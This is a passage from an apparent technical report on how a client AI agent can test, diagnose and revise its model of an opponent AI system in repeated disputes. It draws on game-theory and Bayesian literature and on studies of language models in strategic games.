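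The test also needs more data than the client has. Because the statistic averages over every stage of play, early rounds count repeatedly. With the score function in step 3, the first of ten rounds carries 29% of the weight and the last carries 1%. With an ordinary bell curve, the client's p-value after ten rounds would be above 0.01 whatever the order of the eight escalations. The opponent would have to keep escalating at the same rate for about 26 rounds before the test rejected the opportunist. The simple count gives a p-value of 0.012 after ten rounds, low enough to reject at the common 5% threshold but not at 1%. The heavy weight on early rounds would also make the test slow to detect a change in an opponent's behaviour, for instance after a switch to a new AI model.

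### How often the test is right

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each. The agents chose their actions with probabilities that varied randomly from step to step. The hypothesis about the other agent was correct in half of the interactions and was a different random behaviour in the rest. Such behaviours are usually hard to tell apart, because every action is always possible and the agents do not react to each other. The test was still often correct at close to 100% of steps, and it did as well with 20 possible actions as with two. Raising N from 10 to 50 improved accuracy by up to 10%, but raising it to 100 added almost nothing. The test took less than 10 milliseconds per step.

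One of their three score functions was very poor at detecting wrong hypotheses on its own. It compares how often the agent took each action overall with how often it would have done so if the hypothesis were true. Over thousands of steps, these random behaviours all use each action about equally often, so right and wrong hypotheses received the same score. Adding either of the other two functions solved this, though one pairing needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

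The client could make a similar mistake with any of the three functions. Suppose the opponent escalates 80% of the time under a deadline and 10% of the time otherwise, and three rounds in every seven have a deadline. Its overall rate is then exactly 40%, the same as an opportunist's. The opportunist's probabilities never change, so all three functions depend only on how often the opponent has escalated. The client would have almost no chance of detecting the error, however many rounds it played. It should therefore test the rounds with deadlines separately from the rest.

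Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then turned to agents that adapt to each other. They used 78 small games and three families of behaviour: simple strategies that lead, follow or retaliate, decision trees, and neural networks. The test was generally good at accepting correct hypotheses, but its results for wrong ones were mixed, mainly because it relied only on the play that happened to occur. Each branch of a decision tree sets out how the agent responds to particular past moves by its partner, so the test can't detect an error in a branch if the partner never makes those moves. When the partner was made to play at random, the test detected wrong hypotheses much more often, especially among the decision trees. A client that has always stood firm likewise has no evidence of how its opponent reacts to a settlement.

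The test still missed many wrong hypotheses about neural networks, partly because some networks were formally different but chose each action with almost identical probabilities. Misses of this kind matter less to a forecaster, since two types that behave almost identically give almost identical forecasts.

The test can also reject a correct type. Any threshold allows some false alarms, and this test produces a new p-value after every round, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as play continues. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report the share of steps at which the test was right, but a test can do very well on that measure and still reject a correct type at some point in a long interaction. A client that acted on the first rejection would therefore take a larger risk of a false alarm than the threshold implies. A small N increases this risk because the fitted curve can be badly lopsided.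 The method also assumes that the other agent has no random private information, which would be false of an opponent that responds to private messages from its owner.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend combining p-values with other evidence. After a rejection, the client still has to decide what to add to its model and which fallback strategy to use in the meantime.

### Where beliefs end up without a test

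If the client never tests its types, its beliefs will still tend to settle somewhere. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes where they settle for players who use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs over a set of possibilities that may not include the truth. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy given its beliefs, and believes only in the possibilities closest to the truth. A Nash equilibrium differs only in requiring the beliefs to be correct. The concept is also named after R. H. Berk, who published a result in 1966 on where Bayesian beliefs end up when the model is wrong.

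"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the opponent really escalates with probability q and a type escalates with probability r, the divergence is

K = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

It is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. For a true rate of 80%, the two types give:

- **Opportunist:** 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.33
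- **Restrained:** 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36

The difference between these figures, 1.03, determines how quickly the client becomes convinced. On average, each round multiplies the odds of an opportunist by e^1.03, or about 2.8, and ten rounds produce the factor of 29,000 calculated earlier. The prior affects how long the client takes to become convinced, but not the conclusion it reaches. The divergence of 0.33 never shrinks, however many rounds the client observes, because each type's predictions are fixed.

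The closer type can also lead to the wrong decision. The opportunist is closer whenever the true rate is above about 23%. At a true rate of 25%, standing firm would be worth 0.5, but the client would eventually become certain that it faced an opportunist and settle for 0.4.

Esponda and Pouzo weight the divergence by how often the player meets each situation and takes each action, so a player's actions affect its beliefs. One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is independent of the last, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one whatever the instructor says. An instructor who doesn't allow for this concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and becomes too critical. A client that threatened its opponent after every escalation could make the same mistake, by taking any quiet round that followed by chance as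 proof that threats work.

The main theorem in "Berk-Nash Equilibrium: A Framework for Modeling Agents with Misspecified Models" concerns players who look only one round ahead, in games with small random changes to the payoffs. If the players' behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle.

It also excludes what Esponda and Pouzo call a stark misspecification, in which something happens that has zero probability under every possibility the player considers. The client's model passes this test for the deadline-sensitive opponent, because both types sometimes escalate. It would fail if the opponent could lodge a formal protest and the client recorded it as a protest, since neither type ever protests. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, and no type would be closest.

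If a type gives even one outcome zero probability, a single observation of that outcome rules the type out for good. Esponda and Pouzo describe an agent with two options that succeed 25% and 75% of the time. The agent considers only two possibilities: either the first option never succeeds and the second succeeds 75% of the time, or both succeed 25% of the time. A single success with the first option permanently rules out the first possibility, even if the agent later sees the second option succeed 75% of the time. Similarly, if the client had given restrained opponents a 0% chance of escalation instead of 10%, one log entry wrongly recording an escalation would have ruled them out.

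### What the wrong type costs

After the ten rounds, the client forecasts a 40% chance of escalation and settles from then on. Settling is the right decision in rounds with a deadline, even though the forecast is too low. The true chance of escalation in those rounds is 80%, which makes standing firm worth −0.6.

Once the deadlines end and the opponent's rate of escalation falls to 10%, settling earns the client 0.4 less per round than standing firm, which is then worth 0.8. If the client can see what the opponent would have done, it will stand firm again after 21 consecutive rounds without escalation. Occasional escalations would lengthen the expected wait to about 36 rounds, for a total loss of about 14. If settling ends the round before the opponent has to choose, the client learns nothing more and may keep settling forever.

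The client does no better when rounds with and without deadlines are mixed, even if it always sees the opponent's choice. If more than about 18% of rounds have a deadline, it eventually becomes certain that it faces an opportunist and settles every time. If fewer do, it becomes certain that the opponent is restrained and stands firm every time, so it loses 1 in each round with a deadline. The deadline is what Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, call a decision factor, a part of the history on which an agent bases its choices. They warn that predictions can be very unreliable when a model lacks the relevant factors and cannot reconstruct them.

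*Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure losses from a wrong model. It considers players who each solve their own version of a game in advance and then play their part in that version's equilibrium. A player's game-to-real gap is the payoff it predicted minus the payoff it received. Before the first round, the client's model predicted a payoff of 6.8 from standing firm for ten rounds. The client ended with −6, so its gap was 12.8.

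Ferguson and colleagues calculate the gap for network games, in which each player's best action depends on its neighbours' actions and on an outside influence such as market demand. They prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large even when the players disagree only slightly about that influence or about how strongly they affect one another.

A two-player game shows how this can happen. Each player's best action equals an outside influence of 1 plus 0.9 times the other's action, so both choose 10 in equilibrium. Under the payoffs that Ferguson and colleagues use, each expects 50. If the second player thinks the outside influence is 0.9 instead of 1, it chooses 9 and the first player gets 41, which is 9 less than expected. If the players respond to each other with a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same disagreement produces a gap of 990. But the expected payoff also rises, from 50 to 5,000,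 so the gap is still close to a fifth of it. An analyst should therefore compare a gap with the payoffs at stake before calling it large.

Ferguson and colleagues also found that misjudging a less influential player can matter more than misjudging the most influential one. In an example with ten players, the fourth player's gap was 3.111 when it misjudged the outside influence on the best-connected player and 3.783 when it made the same error about a less well-connected player. The gap depended on how far the effects of the players' actions overlapped in the network.

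In the random simulations, some players did better than they had predicted, so the gap between predicted and actual payoffs can be negative. The gap can also be zero when a wrong model leads to a large loss. For example, a client that settles in every round expects 0.4 and receives 0.4, even when standing firm would have earned 0.8. To detect this loss, the client has to compare its payoff with what another action would have earned, either by sometimes trying that action or by finding evidence about it elsewhere.

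### When a wrong model does better than a right one

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that a model that costs its users money doesn't always disappear, even when they can copy more successful rivals. In the paper, two groups in a society use different models. Each group adopts the beliefs allowed by its model that best fit its experience, then chooses what seems best given those beliefs. The group with the higher actual payoffs grows. A model is stable if a small group of newcomers with a different model cannot do better than its users.

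Their simplest example is a market with two firms, where higher total output lowers the price. A firm that underestimates this effect by half produces more than a correctly informed firm would. Its correctly informed rival sees this and cuts output. The mistaken firm ends up earning an eighth more than it would if both firms were correctly informed. Its error works like a binding commitment to produce a large amount, which a firm with correct beliefs could not credibly make.

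He and Libgober find that a wrong model can gain more from this effect if it allows several possible beliefs, because its users can then learn a different useful error in each situation. They prove that, under certain conditions, a flexible wrong model can displace the correct one when no fixed wrong belief could. Some wrong models also do badly when rare but well when common, because their users learn different things from meeting each other than from meeting users of other models.

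They also study a game in which two players take turns to continue or stop, for up to K turns. Each decision to continue adds g to the total payoff, but a player loses ℓ if the other stops next. When two correctly informed players meet, the first stops at once. Other players wrongly assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at each of its turns, so they continue almost to the end and often earn more. Neither group can drive out the other, and the mistaken players eventually make up 1 − ℓ/(g(K − 2)) of the population, or 75% with ten turns, a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. This result assumes that players continue as often as any equilibrium allows. In a more competitive version, where a player gets nothing if the other stops, players with the correct model always do better.

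The advantage of a wrong model depends on how opponents respond to it. He and Libgober show that a wrong model cannot outperform the correct one if each player's payoff is independent of what the other does. The same is true in a single fixed game where players observe each other's strategies but cannot tell which model an opponent uses. A wrong model also has no advantage in the client's game, because each type escalates at a fixed rate whatever the client does. In a real dispute, an opponent might notice that the client always stands firm and give way to avoid a fight, even if the client stands firm only because it wrongly believes that nobody ever escalates. Years of good results would then be weak evidence that the client's types were correct, and the client would still need to test their predictions against what its opponents do.

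## Finding out what differs: values, beliefs, options or errors

The client has rejected both of its types, so it knows that its model is wrong but not how to correct it. Eight escalations in ten rounds could come from a system that wants to win more than either type does. They could also come from a system with ordinary aims that expects the client to back down, thinks silence at a deadline means losing, or picks its moves almost at random. These explanations all predict the same observations, so the client cannot tell from the observations which one is true. Economists call this an identification problem.

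The problem affects friendly behaviour too. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that a system may cooperate because it cares about its partner, wants something in return, or has the wrong idea of how the partner behaves. A system that looks selfish may simply not have planned far enough ahead. An analyst who assumes that a system always picks the best action for its aims will therefore mistake some of its errors for values.

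### From values to choices

To compare these explanations, an analyst needs a rule that turns values into choices and leaves room for error. The most common one is the softmax rule, also called the logit rule:

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(a′))

Here u(a) is the value of action a to the agent, and the denominator sums over all available actions. The parameter λ is the agent's precision. When λ is 0, the agent picks every action equally often, and when λ is large, it almost always picks the best one. In between, it makes mistakes that lose little value more often than mistakes that lose a lot. With only two actions, the probability of picking the first is P = 1/(1 + e^(−λd)), where d is the first action's value minus the second's.

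So far, the client's model has given each type a fixed rate of escalation. To explain a rate, the client has to say what escalation is worth to the opponent's system. Suppose staying quiet is worth 0, while escalating is worth w if the client gives way and −1 if it doesn't. If the system assigns probability b to the client giving way, escalating has an expected value of bw − (1 − b). With w at 0.5 and b at one third, that value is −0.5. A precision of 4.4 then gives a 10% chance of escalation, the same rate as the restrained type's. Any one of four changes would raise the rate to the 80% in the client's record.

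| What differs | Change from the restrained type | Chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Winning is worth 2.95 instead of 0.5 | 80% |
| Beliefs | The system thinks the client gives way 88% of the time | 80% |
| Options | The system thinks silence at a deadline costs it 0.82 | 80% |
| Errors | The system picks at random from five moves, and the client logs four of them as escalations | 80% |

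If the system had only two moves, random choice would pick each one half the time, so noise alone could not explain the record. Noise becomes a possible explanation when there are more options and most of them count as escalation. In Payne's nuclear tournament, 21 of the 30 options lay above the starting position, so a player choosing at random would have moved above it 70% of the time.

Precision also can't be estimated separately from the scale of the payoffs. If an analyst doubles all the payoffs and halves λ, every probability stays the same, because only the product of λ and the payoffs enters the formula. However much data analysts have, they can't distinguish a system that cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one that cares half as much and chooses twice as precisely. They get round this by fixing the scale. Abels and colleagues, for example, make the sizes of the weights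 on money, equality and the environment add up to 1. The weights then describe the system's relative priorities, and λ describes how closely its choices follow them.

A single payoff weight can also trade off against noise, but here an analyst can separate the two, though only by changing the situation. A system for which winning is worth 5, with a precision of 1.39, escalates 80% of the time, as does the system in the table (w = 2.95, λ = 4.4), so watching more rounds like the first ten can't distinguish them. But if both systems came to think that the client gives way only one time in ten, the noisier system (λ = 1.39) would escalate in 36% of rounds and the other in 7%.

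### Noise or shallow reasoning

Two standard accounts of imperfect play differ in what they assume a player expects from the other side.

In a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player makes softmax errors and correctly anticipates how often the others will make them. In the original game between humans and AIs, if the other side attacks with probability x, attacking is worth 2,000 − 1,000x points more than ignoring. With a precision of 1 per 1,000 points of payoff, the equilibrium requires x = 1/(1 + e^(−(2 − x))), so each side attacks 77% of the time. In the ordinary equilibrium, both sides always attack, so an analyst who used it would see a round of mutual restraint as proof of unusual values. Under quantal response, mutual restraint would happen by chance in about one round in 20.

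Level-k reasoning puts the fault in the expectation instead. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. In the client's dispute, with winning worth 0.5 to the opponent, the opponent's behaviour alternates from level to level:

- **Level 1:** The opponent thinks the client gives way half the time. Escalating is then worth −0.25, so it stays quiet.
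- **Level 2:** It expects a level-1 client. Such a client thinks escalation is a coin toss, which makes standing firm worth 0, so it settles for 0.4. Escalating against it is worth 0.5, and the opponent escalates.
- **Level 3:** It expects a level-2 client, which stands firm because it expects a quiet opponent. The opponent stays quiet again.

An opponent could become dangerous when its owner switches it to an AI model that reasons one step further, even though its payoffs have not changed.

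One way to tell the two accounts apart is to tell the system how its opponent will behave. Errors caused by a wrong expectation should then disappear, while an imprecise system will keep making them. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) similarly separates what a language model expects its opponent to do, whether it finds the best reply when told how the opponent reasons, and what it does on its own.

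Estimates of reasoning depth differ between models and games. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu used a beauty contest, in which each player tries to guess the number closest to a set fraction of the average guess. If the fraction is two thirds and level-0 players guess randomly between 0 and 100, averaging 50, a level-1 player guesses 33 and a level-2 player guesses 22. Lu's agents reasoned between level 0 and level 1, less deeply than people did in experiments.

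Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) covered far more games in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*. They had four models play all 144 two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes without ties. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5 (before and after instruction training), Llama-3.1-Instruct, and GPT-OSS, which reasons at length before it answers. For each game, the researchers worked out which action game theory recommends and how much better or worse that action does than the other one against an opponent who chooses at random.

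The models picked the recommended action in 71% to 89% of cases. Apart from GPT-OSS, they followed the payoff difference about twice as closely as people do. Ferraz and colleagues then fitted a model that combines level-k reasoning with softmax errors. The two Qwen models, Llama and human players all came out near level 1, while GPT-OSS came out at 2.07 and made the most consistent choices. A related model, in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, predicted GPT-OSS's choices on unseen games slightly better. So even with 144 games, the data barely separate two theories of how GPT-OSS reasons, and ten rounds of a single game could not separate them.

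Ferraz and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that could read the payoff difference from the internal activity of all four models. After they controlled for the actual payoffs, a stronger internal signal was associated with more recommended choices only in the instruction-trained Qwen. The increase was about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of the signal. The version without instruction training chose almost identically but showed no such association. Two systems can therefore behave alike in every game an analyst has tried but arrive at their choices differently, so they may not react alike to a new situation. All four models are well behind the current frontier, so the estimates of depth are probably out of date, but this limit on behavioural evidence applies to any model.

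Precision varies with the task, so an analyst can't measure it once and reuse the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, fitted choice models to five language models and 360 people, and estimated precision (how consistently each chose) separately from attitudes to loss and risk. All five models chose more consistently than people in a card game where players had to learn the odds, but only two did in a betting game with known odds.

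### Payoff weights in a crisis over Greenland

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, tried to infer values from behaviour in a setting much closer to a real dispute. Eight AI models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a crisis over American pressure to acquire Greenland. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as a bilateral offer, economic pressure, military posturing or a concession. Adl and Williams report 3,604 completed games.

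They gave every action a fixed effect on the player's own payoff and on others' payoffs, and marked whether it broke a legal or political norm. They then used the softmax rule to find the weights that made each model's choices most probable. The five weights are for the player's own gain, returning kindness or hostility, avoiding unequal outcomes, respecting norms and keeping earlier commitments. The table below shows three of them, and its last column divides the weight on norms by the weight on own gain.

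| Model | Own gain | Avoiding inequality | Respecting norms | Norms ÷ own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.55 | 1.88 | 4.64 | 1.02 |
| Grok 4.2 | 2.81 | 1.19 | 1.82 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.79 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.82 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2.65 | 4.58 | −0.62 | −0.23 |
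| Kimi K2.6 | 2.19 | 5.00 | −1.17 | −0.53 |

The ratio matters because Adl and Williams do not separately estimate precision, which is how consistently a model chooses, so a more consistent model will tend to have larger weights on everything. GPT-5.4 has a higher raw weight on norms than Grok or DeepSeek, but a lower one relative to its weight on its own gain.

The formula also leaves out what a player expects the others to do next, though it includes their past moves. A model that escalates because it expects an attack will therefore look like one that values its own gain or cares little about norms. This makes the clearest result of the simulation hard to interpret. When the prompt presented American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility, the share of escalating actions in the English-language games rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. When it stressed international law and self-determination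 instead, the share was 10.9%. The payoffs for each action were the same throughout. The wording may have changed what the models valued, what they expected from the others, or which actions they considered appropriate to the role.

The estimates also have problems. Adl and Williams tested their method on artificial players with known weights, and the average error was between 56% and 106% of the range of the true values. These tests used 40 choices per player, while the real estimates use about 9,000 or more per model, so some of the error may come from the small samples. The two weights of exactly 5.00 are at the highest value the method allowed. Adl and Williams advise relying on the order of the models rather than the size of the weights.

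Some of the recorded actions were not chosen by a model. When a call to a model failed, which happened in 9% to 14% of its rounds, the program entered a bilateral offer. Dropping all games with such a failure barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the sign of 5 of the 40 weights, all on reciprocity or commitment. The new confidence interval overlapped the old one for only 13 of the 40 weights, so the published intervals understate the uncertainty. Adl and Williams also classify 317 of the 2,572 English-language games as the output of a stand-in program rather than an AI model, and the count of observations shows that the weights in the table include those games. The raw records of the Danish and Chinese games contain no confirmed calls to an AI model, so Adl and Williams treat those results as exploratory.

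The weights also did not predict which models would escalate. The theory behind the game implies that a model will cooperate when three times its weight on reciprocity plus four times its weight on inequality exceeds its weight on own gain. All eight models meet this condition. Kimi meets it by the widest margin, yet it escalated most, in 31.7% of its English-language rounds. Adl and Williams conclude that the condition is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. Their data can't show that it is necessary, because all eight models met it.

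### Asking a system what it values

An easier method would be to measure a system's preferences directly, with standard questions from behavioural economics, and put the answers into the strategic model. Abels and colleagues tested whether this works. They gave three mid-sized language models (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) fifteen sets of choices of the kind economists give people, such as how to divide money with another person or how much to give up for an environmental benefit. The language models also played three games in which a player's earnings can conflict with a partner's or with the state of the environment.

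Abels and colleagues designed the games to reduce the identification problem. The partner was a simple program whose rule the prompt disclosed, so a model had little reason to hold a wrong belief about it. They varied the payoffs over 500 scenarios per game to see how a model weighs one aim against another, and ran 100 of those scenarios ten times each to measure how much its choices vary. Besides the payoff weights and the precision, they estimated how heavily a model discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random.

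With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and the other person's payoff about equally in the questions, but put almost no weight on the partner's payoff in the games. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the questions. Poor planning does not explain the gap, because Abels and colleagues also looked at the last round alone, where there is nothing left to plan for, and the models still earned more for themselves than their answers predicted. A client that interviewed its opponent's system and found it considerate would have learned little about how that system behaves in a dispute.

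Instructions were a better guide. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 sets of instructions with different priorities, and the weights they recovered from the games correlated closely with the intended ones (0.87 to 0.92). However, models instructed to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.42, instead of the intended 1, in a game about sharing a limited resource. The average was 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss and 0.88 in one about paying for a public good. If the client obtains its opponent's instructions, it should still check them against behaviour in a game that resembles the dispute.

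Abels and colleagues also report that the parameters they fitted in one game helped to predict choices in the others, which suggests that the parameters capture something about the system beyond a single setting. But an analyst who only wants a forecast may not need to recover the payoffs. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. After observing a model in 5 to 10 scenarios, they predicted its behaviour in new ones with an average R² of 0.51, so the predictions explained about half of the variation in behaviour. The best result was 0.70. That is useful for so little data, but the forecast could easily be wrong in the one situation the client cares about. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" shifted different models' behaviour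 in opposite directions, so a correction that works for one model may make the forecast worse for another.

### Choosing a run that separates two explanations

Since more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, the client needs a situation in which its explanations predict different behaviour. Za and colleagues used this approach to study why language models sometimes cooperate more with a copy of themselves than with a stranger. The models might favour their own kind (a value), or they might expect a copy to make the same choice as they do (a belief). Pairing a model with a copy can't separate these explanations, because both predict cooperation. Za and colleagues also tested strangers whose choices were correlated with the model's own, and found that the models cooperated with them as much as with a copy. A strategic model may therefore need to link the choices of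 two systems from different developers if each expects the other to choose as it does.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) compared games with and without a known deadline. Two agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended when one attacked or after ten periods. Attacks ended 65% of 80 games when the agents did not know the ten-period limit, and all 80 games when Chupilkin told them. The two versions differed only in what the agents knew, whereas in Payne's tournament the stories changed along with the deadlines.

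The result gives the client another reason why an opponent might escalate near a deadline without wanting to win any more than before. In the last period, a player has no future cooperation to protect, so it attacks. If both players foresee this, they have no reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The agents in Chupilkin's game often gave this argument in their written reasoning. Their explanations may not describe what caused their choices, but the attacks did tend to come early, after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods, rather than in the tenth.

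For the client, the most urgent question is whether its opponent escalates 80% of the time everywhere or only when there is a deadline. Suppose that in the second case it escalates 10% of the time without one. Under either explanation, the probability of exactly eight escalations in the first ten rounds is 30%. The likelihood ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 after a thousand more rounds with deadlines. Rounds without a deadline are different:

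| Five rounds without a deadline | Escalates everywhere | Escalates only under a deadline | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0.0003 | 0.59 | About 1,800 for deadline only |
| One escalation | 0.006 | 0.33 | 51 for deadline only |
| Two escalations | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.4 for deadline only |
| Three escalations | 0.20 | 0.008 | 25 for everywhere |

Five quiet rounds would settle the question unless the client started with very strong reasons to favour the first explanation. Two escalations would barely change the client's view, and it would need more rounds. The client should fill in a table like this before running the test, because the test isn't worth running if every likely outcome has a ratio near 1. Filling it in first also makes an awkward result harder to explain away.

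As in the earlier checks, the client should change only one thing, here the deadline. Mixing rounds with and without deadlines in random order helps keep the effects of other changes, such as new instructions from the opponent's owner partway through, from being mistaken for effects of the deadline.

If the system escalates only under deadlines, the client still won't know why. Three more runs, all with a deadline, would separate the four causes in the first table of this section. In the first run, the client shows the system reliable evidence that the client gives way one time in three. In the second, the client makes clear that staying silent at the deadline carries no penalty. In the third, the client limits the available moves to one that escalates and one quiet move.

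| Cause of the 80% rate | Evidence about the client | Silence costs nothing | Two-move menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Beliefs | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Options | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Random choice | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The escalation rate stays the same in all three runs if the system has unusual values, but also if it does not believe the client. The client should therefore ask the system what it expects after each change, and add a run that lowers what the system can win. If winning were worth nothing, a system with unusual values would escalate about 5% of the time, and disbelief would not explain that result. More than one cause may be present, in which case the rate might fall partway in more than one run.

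The client can skip these runs if it only needs to forecast more rounds with the same deadline and the same menu, since all four causes predict 80% in that case. It needs them if it plans to change something. For example, proof that the client rarely gives way would calm an opponent with a mistaken belief but would not affect one that chooses at random. If the client cannot run a test that separates two of the causes, it should keep both in its model as separate types.

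## Adding the missing behaviour and giving it a probability

Suppose the client has run the test without deadlines, and the opponent stayed quiet in all five rounds. The client's best description of the opponent is now that it escalates in 80% of rounds with a deadline and 10% of rounds without one. No type in the client's model behaves this way, so the model gives such an opponent a probability of zero. Watching more rounds can't raise that probability, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the old probability, and zero times any number is zero.

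The client itself must therefore add the new type. It must also decide how much probability to give that type and which of the old types to take that probability from.

### Keeping the old ratios

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes the best-known answer. When a new possibility is discovered, the probabilities of the old ones all shrink by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the new possibility receives a probability of δ, an old one that had probability p now has (1 − δ)p. For example, if a client gives the deadline-sensitive type a probability of 5%, the restrained type falls from 80% to 76% and the opportunist from 20% to 19%, which keeps the ratio between them at 4 to 1.

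The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. When evidence rules out a possibility, Bayes' rule divides its probability among the remaining ones in proportion to the probabilities they already have. If the client later ruled out the deadline-sensitive type, the 76% and 19% would return to 80% and 20%.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose between bets. Suppose the client used to prefer betting that the opponent is restrained over betting, for the same payoff, that it is an opportunist. Neither bet pays if the opponent is deadline-sensitive, so learning that such opponents exist is no reason to reverse the preference. Similarly, if an urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles and someone adds red ones, drawing black remains as likely as drawing white, however many red marbles were added.

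In the formal theory, a "state" specifies the consequence of every act. A client that can stand firm or settle, and expects either quiet or escalation in response, has four states. If it discovers a third response, such as a formal protest, the number rises to nine. The five extra states are new possibilities, so their probability must come from the original four. If the client instead discovers a third act, such as asking for more time, the number rises to eight, but only because each original state splits in two according to how the opponent would answer the request. The two halves share the original state's probability, so the client's forecast for standing firm should stay the same.

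People can also discover a link between an act and a consequence that they already knew about separately. Karni and Vierø's example is the French hospitals in Panama, where doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The client's discovery is closest to this kind, because the client knew about deadlines and escalation but its model did not allow one to affect the other.

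Reverse Bayesianism leaves the size of δ open. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, quote Karni and Vierø's admission that the theory does not predict how probable the new events are. They show that an analyst who knows the probability of each new consequence can work out all the other probabilities, provided that the outcomes of different acts are independent. Independence is plausible for whether fracking contaminates groundwater and whether imported gas causes a fire, but it fails for two ways of contracting HIV, because both depend on how common the virus is. The client's problem is more like the HIV case because an opponent's type affects its response to everything the client might do. The client therefore has to estimate how each type would respond to each act.

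### When the discovery is also evidence

A discovery can also tell the client something about the old possibilities, in which case the ratios of their probabilities should change. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives the example of a patient who has one of three diseases and assigns a probability of 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to B and C. A doctor then explains that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the test results rule out C2. The patient had never heard of the variants, so he had no probability for the event he has just learned about.

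In Piermont's solution, the patient first extends his old beliefs to cover the variants, for instance by giving C1 and C2 1/8 each. He then applies Bayes' rule as usual, which removes C2 and leaves A with 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, because the evidence didn't contradict any part of either. But A is now four times as likely as C, up from twice as likely.

The answer depends on how the patient divides C. If he thinks nearly all cases of C are C1, his beliefs hardly change, and if he thinks nearly all are C2, the probability of A rises to almost 2/3. Piermont leaves this division to the person's knowledge of the subject. He also identifies an extreme case in which the news rules out part of every old possibility. The old ratios then don't constrain the new ones, and the only remaining rule is that whatever had zero probability before must still have zero.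 Valenzuela-Stookey similarly extends Karni and Vierø's theory to allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states.

The client could face a version of the patient's problem. Suppose its prior of 20% for opportunists came from ten earlier opponents, two of which had escalated often. The client rereads its files and finds that one of those two escalated only under deadlines. That opponent had been counted as an opportunist, so the client should now give 80% to restrained opponents, 10% to opportunists and 10% to deadline-sensitive ones. Reducing both old probabilities proportionally to make room for the new type would give 72%, 18% and 10%. This would take eight points from the restrained type, although nothing in the files is evidence against it. The client should therefore check where its old probabilities came from before using reverse Bayesianism.

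People seem to make a similar distinction. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found that experimental participants did not systematically depart from the old ratios when the new world contained parts of the old one. But when a change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their model of the old world with a completely different one.

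*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier working paper, describes two of the experiments. In one, participants watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 and 36 marked with a prize of 190. The experimenters then tipped in the contents of a second urn, which contained a new prize. Participants estimated the chance of each prize before and after this. Beforehand, they gave on average no probability to a prize they had not seen, even if the experimenters had warned them that new prizes might be added. Afterwards, the ratio of their estimates for the two old prizes was consistent with reverse Bayesianism. In the other, participants drew marbles from an urn without knowing which colours it contained. Their estimates again fitted the rule, although they made well-known errors in ordinary Bayesian updating.

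In the first experiment, keeping the old ratio was correct because the old balls were still in the urn. An analyst can rarely be so sure that the old ratio still applies. If the client has confirmed that its opponent still runs the same version of its AI system, the urn is a fair comparison. But if the opponent has replaced the system, the ratio between restrained and opportunist behaviour in the old one may be of very little use in predicting what the new one will do.

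### Replacing the whole model

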